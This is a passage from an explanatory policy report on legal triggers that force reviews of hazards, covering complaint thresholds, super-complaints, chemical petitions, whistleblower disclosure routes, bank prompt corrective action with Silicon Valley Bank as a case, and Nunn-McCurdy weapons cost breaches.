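Many of the misses at a threshold of three are delays, because a site that stays dangerous will keep drawing complaints. If the office starts a new count every six months, it will have reviewed about 19 of the 20 dangerous sites within two years, along with some 560 safe ones. It would find more of the dangerous sites than a threshold of two does in its first six months, with fewer wasted reviews. This is a good reason to choose a higher threshold for slow nuisances such as damp or noise, but not for a dam that could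 fail within the year.

Real sites also differ in how many people use them, which this example leaves out. A footbridge that 10,000 people cross each day will draw more complaints than an identical one on a farm. If a safe but busy site averages two complaints in six months, it has a 32% chance of reaching three. The office could count complaints per thousand users, as drug regulators compare one drug's reports with the rest. But dividing by the number of users can hide a danger, as the figures for Washington's airport did. A site that harms many people deserves attention even if the risk per visit is low.

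### Duplicates, campaigns and scattered files

Counting rules treat each warning as a report of something separate. Suppose everyone in the example complains to both the police and the council, and a clerk enters both copies in one register. Every complaint then counts twice, so a site needs only two real complaints to reach a threshold of three. The office reviews 900 safe sites instead of the 144 it had planned for.

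Splitting complaints between offices causes the opposite error. If half the complaints about each site go to the police and half to the council, and neither sees the other's file, each office receives an average of 1.5 complaints about a dangerous site. The chance that at least one office receives three or more falls from 58% to 35%, so the two offices together find only seven of the 20 dangerous sites.

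The Washington records had both problems. Pilots, controllers and soldiers reported to at least six systems, some of which outsiders could not search, and the NTSB noted that several reports might describe the same event. A shared register of the time and place of each incident would help with both problems. Staff could merge two accounts of one close call and still see that ten crews had reported the same stretch of river.

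A law should also say which warnings to count together. Section 37 defines a product model by features that could affect safety, such as its design and the warnings it carries, so a manufacturer cannot restart the count by changing only the colour and model number. A definition can also be too broad. If a council counted every complaint about a housing estate together, it would reach three in almost any week without learning which building was dangerous.

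People can inflate a count of warnings deliberately or in good faith. Dourado and Russell found in *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (2016) that one household made 6,852 of the 8,760 noise complaints that a Washington airport received in 2015. Publicity can also inflate a count. After a manufacturer changed the formula of a thyroid medicine, reports of side effects in New Zealand rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *Thyroxine*, 2009). Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets, and much of the surge followed news coverage.

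A low threshold makes it easy to flood an office with warnings. In the example, 450 coordinated letters about 150 safe sites would roughly double the office's workload for six months. A flood can also hide a danger when the rule depends on a ratio. If a campaign adds 1,600 reports of headaches to the 400 reports about the new drug, liver failure falls from 3% of the drug's reports to 0.6%, and the PRR falls from 6 to 1.2. The drug then no longer meets the cut-off, even though the 12 cases of liver failure are still in the database.

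An office shouldn't ignore complaints because they are organised, since residents of a dangerous building have good reason to organise. It would do better to count only warnings that contain new information. A second letter about the same crack would not add to the total, but a letter reporting that the crack had widened would, even if it came from the same person. Once a review has found a site safe, the office could count later warnings only if they describe something the reviewer did not examine. This limit should expire after a year or so, so that officials can't rely on an old finding indefinitely.

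Someone has to decide whether each warning is new, so an office that doesn't want to respond could stop the count from rising by deciding that later warnings are not new. The law could reduce this risk by requiring staff to record why they excluded a warning and to tell the person who sent it. The record could also state whether the warnings are independent.

### Giving some warnings more weight

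A legislature can give warnings different numbers of points instead of counting them equally. A complaint from a member of the public might score one point, a report from someone who had inspected the site two, and a report of an injury three. If a review were required at three points, one injury report would trigger it, as would an inspection report and a single complaint. The office could still handle an isolated complaint about peeling paint in the ordinary way.

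If a law gives a warning points for its source, those points should be set carefully. A licensed engineer is more likely than a passer-by to recognise a failing beam, but the passer-by may be the only person who was there when it moved. Points could also depend on past accuracy, since a person who has sent 50 false alarms has earned some scepticism. But a rule that gives such a person no points would let an office ignore a correct warning from them.

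Points for severity are easier to defend, as long as the statute ties them to facts. FAA staff used their own judgment to rate how serious each flagged encounter was, and a safety manager told the NTSB that reviewers might differ on what counted as a possible collision. If a law had required a review after three near collisions, the official count from those 874 encounters would have been zero. Defining a near collision by a distance in feet would have left much less room for judgment.

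### When one warning is enough

Waiting for a second warning makes sense only if one is likely to come and the harm in the meantime is bearable. In the example with 10,000 sites, a site with exactly one complaint has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a site with exactly two has about a 1 in 170 chance. Suppose a review costs £5,000 and always finds and fixes the danger. If a dangerous site would otherwise do £1 million of damage, a review pays for itself when the chance is at least 1 in 200, so the office should wait for the second complaint. If the damage would be £10 million, the threshold is 1 in 2,000 and one complaint is enough.

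These figures treat all complaints as equally informative. A specific report from someone who has seen the danger raises the probability much more than a vague one, so it can justify a review even when the possible damage is smaller. In the invented dam example, the inspector's letter about cloudy water is such a warning. She had seen the leak herself, and a failure could have killed people before anyone sent a second warning.

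American product law already has a rule for such cases, alongside its count of lawsuits. Section 15(b) of the same Act (OpenJurist, *15 USC 2064*) requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to "immediately inform" the CPSC when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, unless it knows that the agency already has adequate information. One incident can be enough to trigger this duty. Section 37 is a useful backstop because a company might persuade itself that a single injury was the customer's fault, but will find that harder to believe after paying three plaintiffs.

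The same combination would suit most safety offices. A single credible, specific warning of death or irreversible damage would require a prompt review, and so would an accumulation of lesser warnings. This would give people an incentive to describe every problem as deadly, so the statute should require supporting facts, such as a measurement, a photograph or the name of a witness. An official who decides that a warning does not qualify should have to give reasons within days and still add it to the count.

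## How can outsiders and insiders force a review?

A count trigger doesn't help someone who has a single serious warning backed by good evidence, but several British and American laws let such people force a response. Consumer groups can demand a reasoned reply from a regulator, and anyone can petition the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a chemical and sue if it refuses. Federal employees can have a warning about their own agency sent to its head for investigation, and intelligence staff can have one sent to Congress.

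### Super-complaints

Under section 11 of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, headed *Super-complaints to OFT*, a designated consumer body can complain that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The competition regulator, now the Competition and Markets Authority, must publish a response within 90 days saying whether it will act, what it will do and why. Ministers can extend the procedure to other regulators under a provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Super-complaints to regulators other than CMA*.

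Consumer groups have probably used this right less than once a year on average. In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's loan repayments after illness or job loss. Banks had sold it to many people who could never have claimed. The regulator replied that December, as the 90-day limit required, and promised a study of the market. The study led to a ban on selling the insurance together with a loan, but the ban took effect only in 2012, more than six years after the complaint. Banks eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation, mostly because of court rulings and action by the financial regulator.

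Even so, a quick decision is worth having. Campaigners can also make super-complaints about policing in England and Wales, but the rules for these complaints set no deadline for the final answer. Two groups complained in December 2018 that police were passing crime victims' details to immigration officials, and they waited until December 2020 for the report.

A newer version, in force since 31 December 2025, lets organisations that meet the criteria in the *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* complain about online services to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The complaint must concern a systemic problem, such as a feature of a service that presents a material risk of significant harm to users or the public, according to SCL's *Super-complaints regime for online safety due to come into force* (2025). Ofcom must respond within 90 days unless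 it needs more information, as Bristows' *Ofcom's new super-complaints regime under the Online Safety Act enters force* explains.

The Online Safety Act has no fixed list of complainants, so Ofcom first decides whether the organisation qualifies. According to Westminster Brief, Ofcom has 30 days to decide, or 15 if it has accepted the organisation in the past five years. A new complainant may therefore wait 120 days in total for an answer. Ministers restricted Ofcom's ability to extend that wait by repeatedly pausing the deadline to ask questions, according to a June 2025 statement on Parallel Parliament.

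### Petitions about chemicals

EPA's *TSCA Section 21* explains that anyone can use Section 21 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act to petition the agency to make, amend or repeal certain rules, including rules that restrict a chemical or require companies to test it. EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the petition. It must promptly begin an appropriate proceeding if it grants the petition, or publish its reasons if it denies it.

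If EPA refuses the petition or does not answer within 90 days, the petitioner has 60 days to sue, according to the statutory text on GovInfo, so EPA cannot avoid a lawsuit by staying silent. For most petitions that seek a new rule, the judge considers the evidence afresh, unlike in ordinary judicial review. The petitioner can win by showing that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk.

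Few people use the procedure, and EPA refuses most petitions. Hansen (2024), in *TSCA Section 21 Petition Trends Pre- and Post-Lautenberg*, counted 19 petitions from 2007 to 2015, of which EPA granted four. From 2016 to June 2024 it decided 14 and granted two. EPA has since granted one more and refused another, which makes seven grants in 35 decisions. It initially refused one of those seven, a petition to require tests of 54 "forever chemicals", in January 2021, then reconsidered after a change of president and granted it that December.

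Granting a petition starts a proceeding but sets no date for finishing it. Three Native American tribes petitioned in August 2023 against 6PPD, a chemical in tyres. EPA granted the petition within about three months, and a year later it published a notice asking for information. EPA also issued a reporting rule on cadmium after a petition, then withdrew it 11 days later because industry found it confusing. The lawsuit over lead dust, in which a court found a continuing duty to update the standards, also began with a petition, which EPA had granted in 2009.

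Lawsuits have sometimes worked better. EPA refused two petitions for fuller reporting on asbestos, but in December 2020 a federal judge in California ruled for the petitioners, and EPA issued a reporting rule in 2023. That rule only required companies to supply information, though, and a judge can order that more easily than a restriction on a chemical.

### The fluoride petition

Public water systems in the United States have added fluoride to drinking water since 1945 to protect teeth. The government recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre. In November 2016 Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and other groups petitioned EPA to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride harms children's developing brains. EPA refused in early 2017, and the groups sued.

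EPA argued that petitioners should have to supply the equivalent of its own full risk evaluation, a standard few charities could have met. Judge Edward Chen rejected this argument in 2019, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Orders EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water under TSCA*. He held a trial in 2020, then paused the case to wait for a review of the science by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. A second trial followed in early 2024.

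In September 2024 Chen ruled that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre presents an unreasonable risk of lower IQ in children, and ordered EPA to begin making a rule. No court had ever ordered EPA to start work on restricting a chemical after the agency refused a petition. CBS News' *Federal court rules against EPA in lawsuit over fluoride in water* reported that Chen did not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful. The federal review had linked lower IQ to higher concentrations than most Americans drink and called for more research on ordinary levels, but Chen thought the margin of safety was too small. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others question the review.

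EPA appealed on legal grounds and did not ask the appeals court to re-examine the science. In May 2026 the appeals court cancelled the order. It held that Chen had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case" when he insisted on waiting for the federal review, even though both sides had asked him to rule on the evidence from the first trial. The court took no position on whether fluoride at this level is dangerous, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes. Chen must now decide whether the plaintiffs have the right to sue and, if they do, rule again using only the first trial's evidence.

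The plaintiffs want the appeals court to reconsider. They argue that EPA never raised this objection in Chen's court and had itself called the federal review central to the case, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling* in the sympathetic newsletter tdefender. Connett and Reeves (2026) told the Supreme Court in August, in *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*, that they had asked the appeals court to clarify its instructions. The Supreme Court extended the plaintiffs' deadline to petition it to 18 October 2026 (Supreme Court, *No. 26A179*, 2026).

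EPA took about three months to answer this petition, but nearly ten years after the filing, no order is in force. The plaintiffs asked for $9.5 million in legal fees in December 2025, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*, so only a well-funded group, or one with lawyers willing to wait years for payment, could follow the same route. The appeals court's reasoning makes sense for a contest between two parties but is awkward for a review of a hazard, because an agency examining fluoride today would start with the newest studies, which Chen may not look at.

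The petition may have had more influence outside the courtroom. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, and EPA has begun its own review under the Safe Drinking Water Act, well before the next one was due in 2030. The extent of the lawsuit's role is unclear because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of fluoridation, became health secretary in the same period.

### Disclosures to the Special Counsel

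Federal employees can take a warning to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that also protects them from retaliation. The procedure is in section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. It covers violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the disclosure shows one of these things. If so, the Special Counsel sends the disclosure to the agency head, who must investigate and return a signed report within 60 days, or longer if the Special Counsel agrees. The report must describe the evidence and any action the agency plans to take. The Special Counsel then judges whether the findings appear reasonable and sends the report to the President and Congress, with any comments from the whistleblower.

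This law does require a review, but the agency investigates itself, so the main safeguard is the Special Counsel's judgment of the agency's report. In June 2014 Carolyn Lerner, then Special Counsel, wrote to President Obama about a pattern in reports from the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose medical inspectors would confirm a whistleblower's claims but deny that the problems had affected patients. In one case, a patient at a psychiatric facility in Massachusetts had waited about eight years for a full psychiatric evaluation. The department reorganised the inspectors' office within weeks of the letter. Any one report might have passed as an isolated problem, but Lerner could see the pattern because she received them all.

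Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has 'growing staffing concerns' amid record caseload* reports that the Office of Special Counsel received 1,757 disclosures in the 2024 financial year, 57% above the average of the previous five years. The office said it had met the 45-day limit in 99% of cases. But agencies substantiate very few disclosures. A law firm's press release, ABNewswire's *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed, New 14-Year Data Analysis Reveals* (2026), counts 44 substantiated cases in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. The 34 cases in 2024 equal about 2% of that year's disclosures, though many of the substantiated cases will have begun earlier.

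The firm attributes the office's speed to closing cases quickly at the first stage. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) calls 2025 one of the most productive years in the office's history. Both could be right, because an official can meet a 45-day limit by rejecting a disclosure as easily as by referring it. The low share of substantiated cases doesn't prove that the office screens disclosures badly, since many may be weak or belong elsewhere. An outside auditor could check the screening by re-examining a random sample of rejected disclosures.

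### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence staff often can't describe a problem without revealing secrets, so Congress created a separate procedure for them in 1998. An employee takes a complaint about an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The law gives the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies 14 days to decide whether a complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who "shall" forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

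In 2019 this procedure stopped at its last step. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the next election, partly in a phone call with its president. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire therefore had until 2 September to forward it.

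He asked the Justice Department for advice instead. Its lawyers concluded that the complaint wasn't an "urgent concern". At the time, the statute covered serious problems with an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director, and the lawyers reasoned that a president's diplomatic call was not such an activity. On that reading, the seven-day duty had never begun.

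This reading had some basis, because Congress had written the definition with the intelligence agencies in mind. But the law required the inspector general to assess the complaint and gave the Director no express power to overrule him. Atkinson argued that the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference. About 70 inspectors general across the government later urged the Justice Department, through their council, to withdraw its opinion.

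Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Congress might not otherwise have known to ask for it. The House committee issued a subpoena, newspapers found out, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it. The full procedure should have taken no more than 21 days.

In 2022, Congress gave the inspector general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, and extended the definition to intelligence activities anywhere in the federal government. A president can still remove the inspector general, as Trump did with Atkinson in April 2020.

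### Who decides whether a warning qualifies?

Every one of these laws filters warnings, by limiting who may send one, by testing what it contains, or both.

| Route | Who can use it | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer super-complaint | Bodies that ministers have designated | The regulator that must reply |
| Online safety super-complaint | Organisations that meet published criteria | Ofcom, which must also reply |
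| Section 21 petition | Anyone | EPA, then a court |
| Section 1213 disclosure | Federal employees, former employees and job applicants | The Special Counsel |
| Urgent concern | Intelligence employees and contractors | An inspector general |

Designating a body before any dispute begins settles its standing to complain, so the regulator has less room to argue about who is complaining. The body applies to the government and shows that it is independent and impartial, as Consumer Scotland, a public body, did in 2025 (Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application* describes the process). However, the first people to notice a new danger may not belong to a designated body. Ministers therefore widened the online safety criteria to let newer expert organisations qualify without a long record of published research.

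Section 21 lets anyone petition EPA, but the petition itself must justify the request. In August 2021 one man filed two petitions within about two weeks, one about chemicals in cigarettes and the other about chemicals in cosmetics. EPA refused both, mainly because the Act does not let it regulate those products. Handling such petitions took the agency some work, but it could reject them on legal grounds without studying the chemistry.

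The 2019 dispute suggests that who applies a test matters more than how strict the test is. "Substantial likelihood" is a demanding standard, but the Special Counsel, who applies it, has no stake in an agency's reputation. An agency head deciding whether complaints about a superior meet even a lenient definition would have a strong reason to find that they don't.

### Protecting the person who warns

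An employee who complains may lose a career, whereas a consumer charity risks little, so an employee's right to force a review is of little use without protection from reprisal. Federal law forbids agencies from punishing most civil servants for disclosures like those in section 1213. An employee who is punished anyway can complain to the Special Counsel, who can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees.

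These offices need people in charge. The Board lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and could not decide appeals, so thousands of cases piled up. PEER, a group that supports public employees who report environmental wrongdoing, complained after the Trump administration removed the leaders of both the Board and the Office of Special Counsel in 2025. The law firm's analysis also found that favourable outcomes for whistleblowers fell from 450 in 2024 to 397 in 2025, while complaints rose by 64%. The Office of Special Counsel's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows that the office's budget has stayed at about $31.6 million for three years.

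Intelligence staff have weaker protection. The law forbids reprisals against them too, but they must generally seek a remedy from inspectors general and review panels inside the executive branch rather than from a court. Inspectors general must normally keep a complainant's name secret, which helps, but anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few people could have known the facts. In 2019 the president and some of his allies publicly demanded to know who had complained.

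### Reviewing secret warnings

Under Section 1213, if a disclosure involves foreign intelligence information that the law forbids anyone to reveal, the Special Counsel sends it to the national security adviser and the two congressional intelligence committees instead of the agency head. The recipients have security clearances, and some do not work for the President, but nobody then has a duty to investigate or report back.

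Legislators who receive secrets may be unable to act on them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he had concerns but could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in December 2005.

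Under a duty to respond to secret warnings, the recipient should therefore have a clearance, cleared lawyers and technical staff, and a right to a written answer. The dates of the warning and the answer can often be public even when the contents can't. Atkinson's letter of 9 September started a political fight over a complaint, though it disclosed little more than that the complaint existed and that the committees had not received it.

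### Do organised groups capture the agenda?

Critics object that these rights let organised groups choose an agency's work. Because an agency has limited staff, every petition with a deadline displaces other work. If that work concerned another hazard, the people it harms may have no lawyer and may never find out that the agency set it aside.

The best evidence on how outsiders can force a review comes from American endangered species law, which lets anyone petition the government to protect a species and sets deadlines for answering. From 1994 to 2006, the US Fish and Wildlife Service received petitions covering about 20 species a year. Over the next four years, it received petitions covering more than 1,200 species, and two environmental groups filed many of those petitions. The groups sued over missed deadlines, and the agency asked Congress to cap what it could spend on petitions because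 they were using up the budget for other species.

But the groups' choices were not obviously worse than the agency's. A 2012 paper in *Science* by Brosi and Biber compared species that outsiders had petitioned or sued over with species the agency had picked itself. The species outsiders chose were at least as threatened, by the agency's own scores. They were also more likely to conflict with development, which suggests that officials had been avoiding politically difficult cases. The comparison covers only biological threat, so it does not show that the extra spending on petitions was worthwhile.

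Section 21 has produced no such flood. Two petitions a year are too few to dominate EPA's agenda, although one successful lawsuit could commit the agency to years of work on a chemical it had not chosen. Industry has also used the procedure. Between March and May 2025, companies and their allies filed five petitions to loosen chemical rules, then withdrew them all without explanation, as Inside EPA's *EPA Closes Out Last Pending TSCA Section 21 Petition Seeking Rule Changes* (2025) reported. That November, EPA proposed several exemptions that one of the petitions had requested. The companies may have found they could get what they wanted without a petition.

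An agency's agenda isn't neutral without petitions, because companies and politicians already influence it through meetings and phone calls that leave little public record. Anyone can read a petition and a published refusal, and they most help groups that can't get a meeting. The endangered species figures still justify some limit on volume. The online safety rules restrict an organisation from submitting several complaints within six months, but let it ask Ofcom to consider a new complaint in place of the earlier one. A group that discovers a worse danger can put it first, and Ofcom still has only one of its complaints to answer.

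## What happens when a measured limit sets off the review?

A measured trigger requires officials to act when a quantity they already track crosses a fixed limit. Unlike complaints, petitions and expert recommendations, it does not depend on somebody deciding to send a warning. Two American laws have worked this way for decades, one for banks that run short of capital and the other for weapons programs that run over budget.

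### When US regulators must close a bank

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid everything it owed. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits up to $250,000. In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, in section 1831o of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. The rule sorts banks into five categories by how much capital they have, and regulators set the exact limits.

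| Category | Capital | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Well above the minimum | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | At or above the minimum | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below the minimum on any measure | The bank submits a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and may not expand without an accepted plan |
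| Significantly undercapitalised | Far below the minimum on any measure | The regulator takes at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or dismiss directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Below a limit that regulators must set at 2% of total assets or higher | The regulator puts the bank into receivership within 90 days, or justifies another course |

The 90-day rule is strict because a regulator must keep renewing any decision to delay. To keep a critically undercapitalised bank open, the regulator must record why that would be better and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund. The decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If a bank crosses the limit on 1 January, the first deadline falls on 1 April and the next two around the end of June and the end of September.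 If its average capital is still below the limit in the quarter that begins 270 days after the crossing, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The one exception requires, among other things, the heads of both agencies to certify that they don't expect the bank to fail.

The rule seemed to work at first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of undercapitalised banks and thrifts had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. A strong economy explained part of the fall. The financial crisis followed, and by June 2011 more than 300 insured institutions had failed, at a cost to the fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). According to *GAO*, an account of the study in the trade paper American Banker, banks that went through prompt corrective action before failing did not cost the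 fund much less than those that had not. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites research that found a higher average loss rate on failed banks than before the rule existed. The severity of the crisis may account for some of that difference.

GAO attributes this to capital being a lagging indicator, which changes only after trouble has begun. Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 million of assets, $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. Half its assets are long-term government bonds. Interest rates rise, and the market price of the bonds falls by 14%. If the bank intends to hold the bonds until they mature, it can keep valuing them at what it paid, and its reported capital stays at $8 million. But if depositors want their money and the bank has to sell the bonds, it loses $7 million. That leaves $1 million of capital against $93 million of assets, or about 1.1%, and the bank drops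 from a healthy capital category to the lowest one in a day.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed in much this way in March 2023. Its parent group's assets had grown from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank invested much of the new money in long-term securities, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the securities lost value and clients began to withdraw money. According to *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, SVB announced on 8 March that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's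 inspector general later estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion, in a summary that the research blog beSpacific reposted.

Prompt corrective action never applied. At the end of 2022, the parent company's main capital ratio was 12%, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

Supervisors had nevertheless found many problems. Federal Reserve examiners write up each problem as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, 12 of them urgent.

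| Year opened | Findings still open at failure | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | Oversight of technology |
| 2020 | 2 | Computer security |
| 2021 | 12 | Six on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash (2 November); most of the rest on technology, data and suppliers |
| 2022 | 15 | Three on the board, internal audit and risk management (31 May); one on interest-rate risk (15 November); most of the rest on computer security |
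| 2023 | 1 | Suppliers |

Officials told GAO that SVB had about three times as many findings as the average bank in its supervisory group. The Federal Reserve's procedures called for examiners to consider the number and importance of open findings, but set no number at which they had to act.

One Federal Reserve trigger was met before SVB failed. Under the Fed's rating system, a "Deficient-1" grade on any of three components creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action. Supervisors considered giving SVB that grade for governance in late 2021, but decided they lacked enough support because an earlier team had rated the group satisfactory only a few months before. They gave the grade on 17 August 2022 and then began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to repairs. Several offices reviewed the draft and waited to see whether upcoming examinations would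 add to it. It was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the grade. A 60-day deadline for responding would have expired on 16 October 2022, nearly five months before the failure.

The other large bank to fail that weekend, Signature Bank in New York, had a similar history. Its capital exceeded the requirements. In 2018, the FDIC first made several recommendations about its liquidity, which were still unresolved when it failed. The FDIC took enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

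### Triggers other than capital

GAO has argued for a different kind of trigger since before prompt corrective action became law. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices, after finding that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Congress added standards for matters such as management and interest-rate risk, but in 1994 gave regulators wide discretion over whether to enforce them. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they had never used these standards to escalate a concern, and the FDIC had used them for this three times since January 2018.

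GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers beyond capital, but the regulators decided not to ask Congress for them. The Dodd-Frank Act had already required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large banking groups, using a wider range of measures. The Federal Reserve proposed rules in 2012 but never finished them.

After the 2023 failures, GAO recommended that Congress consider triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk, heavy concentration in one kind of asset and poor management. It also recommended that the Federal Reserve add measurable criteria to its escalation procedures, and the Federal Reserve agreed. GAO's tracker lists both recommendations as open. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and on 7 August 2026 the Federal Reserve's staff said they were still evaluating their procedures.

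FDIC officials accepted that such triggers would be cheap to run and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but they doubted that the next crisis would involve the same mistakes. This is a serious objection. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing capital ratios with a ratio that compares a bank's resources with its bad loans. That ratio might have caught many of the banks that failed after 2007. It would probably have missed SVB, whose trouble came largely from government-backed securities that were certain to pay out eventually.

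### Weapons that run over budget

The Nunn-McCurdy Act uses unit cost as the trigger for reviewing major US weapons programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines unit cost in two ways. One is the total cost of development, purchase and construction divided by the number of units, and the other counts only the purchase cost.

| Breach | Growth over the current estimate | Growth over the original estimate |
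|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

After either kind of breach, the military service must notify Congress, generally within 45 days of the end of the quarter or of the report that revealed the cost growth. After a critical breach, the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* also requires the Secretary of Defense to find the root cause and reassess the programme. The Secretary must then end the programme unless he or she certifies to Congress that, among other things, the weapon is essential to national security, no cheaper alternative would do the job and the new cost estimate is reasonable.

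One example is the Sentinel programme, which is to replace the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The 2020 estimate was about $118 million per missile, including a share of the silos and command centres, so the threshold was about $136 million for a significant breach and $147.5 million for a critical one. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach on 18 January 2024, according to DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*. By then the estimate was about $162 million. The Washington Times (2024) reported the 37% overrun, a delay of at least two years, and that most observers expected the programme to survive.

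In July 2024 the department certified Sentinel at about $214 million per missile, 81% above the 2020 estimate, for a total of roughly $141 billion. It also withdrew the programme's earlier approval to enter full development and ordered a restructuring. The review found an overrun more than twice as large as the one already known, which is useful information for a legislature, and it led to changes in the plan. But cancellation was never likely, because the department considered the weapon essential to nuclear deterrence.

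The Act ends few programmes. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites a count of 37 programmes with significant or critical breaches between 2007 and 2016, of which four, or about one in nine, ended through the Act. The share must be at least as high for critical breaches alone, since only those can lead to termination under the Act. The Act may also discourage some overruns or lead the services to drop a weak programme before the limit forces a review, but a count of terminations would not capture these effects.

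The number is low partly because the department that wants the weapon also signs the certificate. Banking law is stricter on this point, because a regulator needs the agreement of the agency that would bear the loss. PolicyRisk's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, a copy of the section from April 2026, still contains the presumption of termination. H.R. 4372, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar the Secretary from certifying a programme after a second critical breach.

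### How a limit can mislead

A measured limit has a great advantage: nobody can argue for long about whether it has been crossed, although people can still influence the measured figure. Air Force officials could not treat a 37% overrun as a matter of judgment, as the Federal Reserve's staff could with SVB's governance.

The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank changed the liquidity and interest-rate assumptions in its internal models, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. A legal trigger based on those models would have encouraged more such changes. Supervisors would have needed to set the assumptions themselves or use simple quantities, such as the share of deposits above the insured limit.

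In weapons programmes, the easiest thing to change is the baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that the Defense Department may revise a programme's baseline after a breach. If Sentinel's new baseline is $214 million, the next critical breach will come at about $268 million, or 127% above the 2020 estimate. There is a reasonable case for a reset, since a programme permanently in breach would produce a stream of identical reports. But under H.R. 4372 the new baseline would also determine when a second breach occurred, so the department would have a strong reason to set it high.

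Unit cost can also rise when nobody has overspent. Suppose developing a new aircraft costs $10 billion and building each one costs $100 million. A hundred of them cost $20 billion, or $200 million each. If Congress cuts the order to 50, the total falls to $15 billion but the unit cost rises by 50% to $300 million, which is enough for a critical breach. Something like this happened to the navy's Zumwalt destroyer in 2010, after the order fell from ten ships to three.

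### Would a count of open findings have done better?

A limit on SVB's open findings would have triggered a review long before its capital ratio moved. GAO found that 17 were open at the end of 2019. Of the 31 findings still open when the bank failed, 15 had been issued by 2 November 2021, 20 by 24 June 2022 and 30 by 21 December 2022. The number open on each of these three dates was higher, because examiners later closed other findings. If the law had required a formal decision at 20 open findings, about twice the average for similar banks, the time limit for that decision would have started at least eight months before the run.

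That decision might have been about computer security rather than liquidity or interest-rate risk, because the total number of findings would have prompted the review. Only seven of the 31 findings concerned those two risks, and many of the others dealt with computer systems. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had been assertive about compliance and governance, but not about the risks that sank the bank. GAO linked three of the 17 findings open in 2019 to liquidity and risk management.

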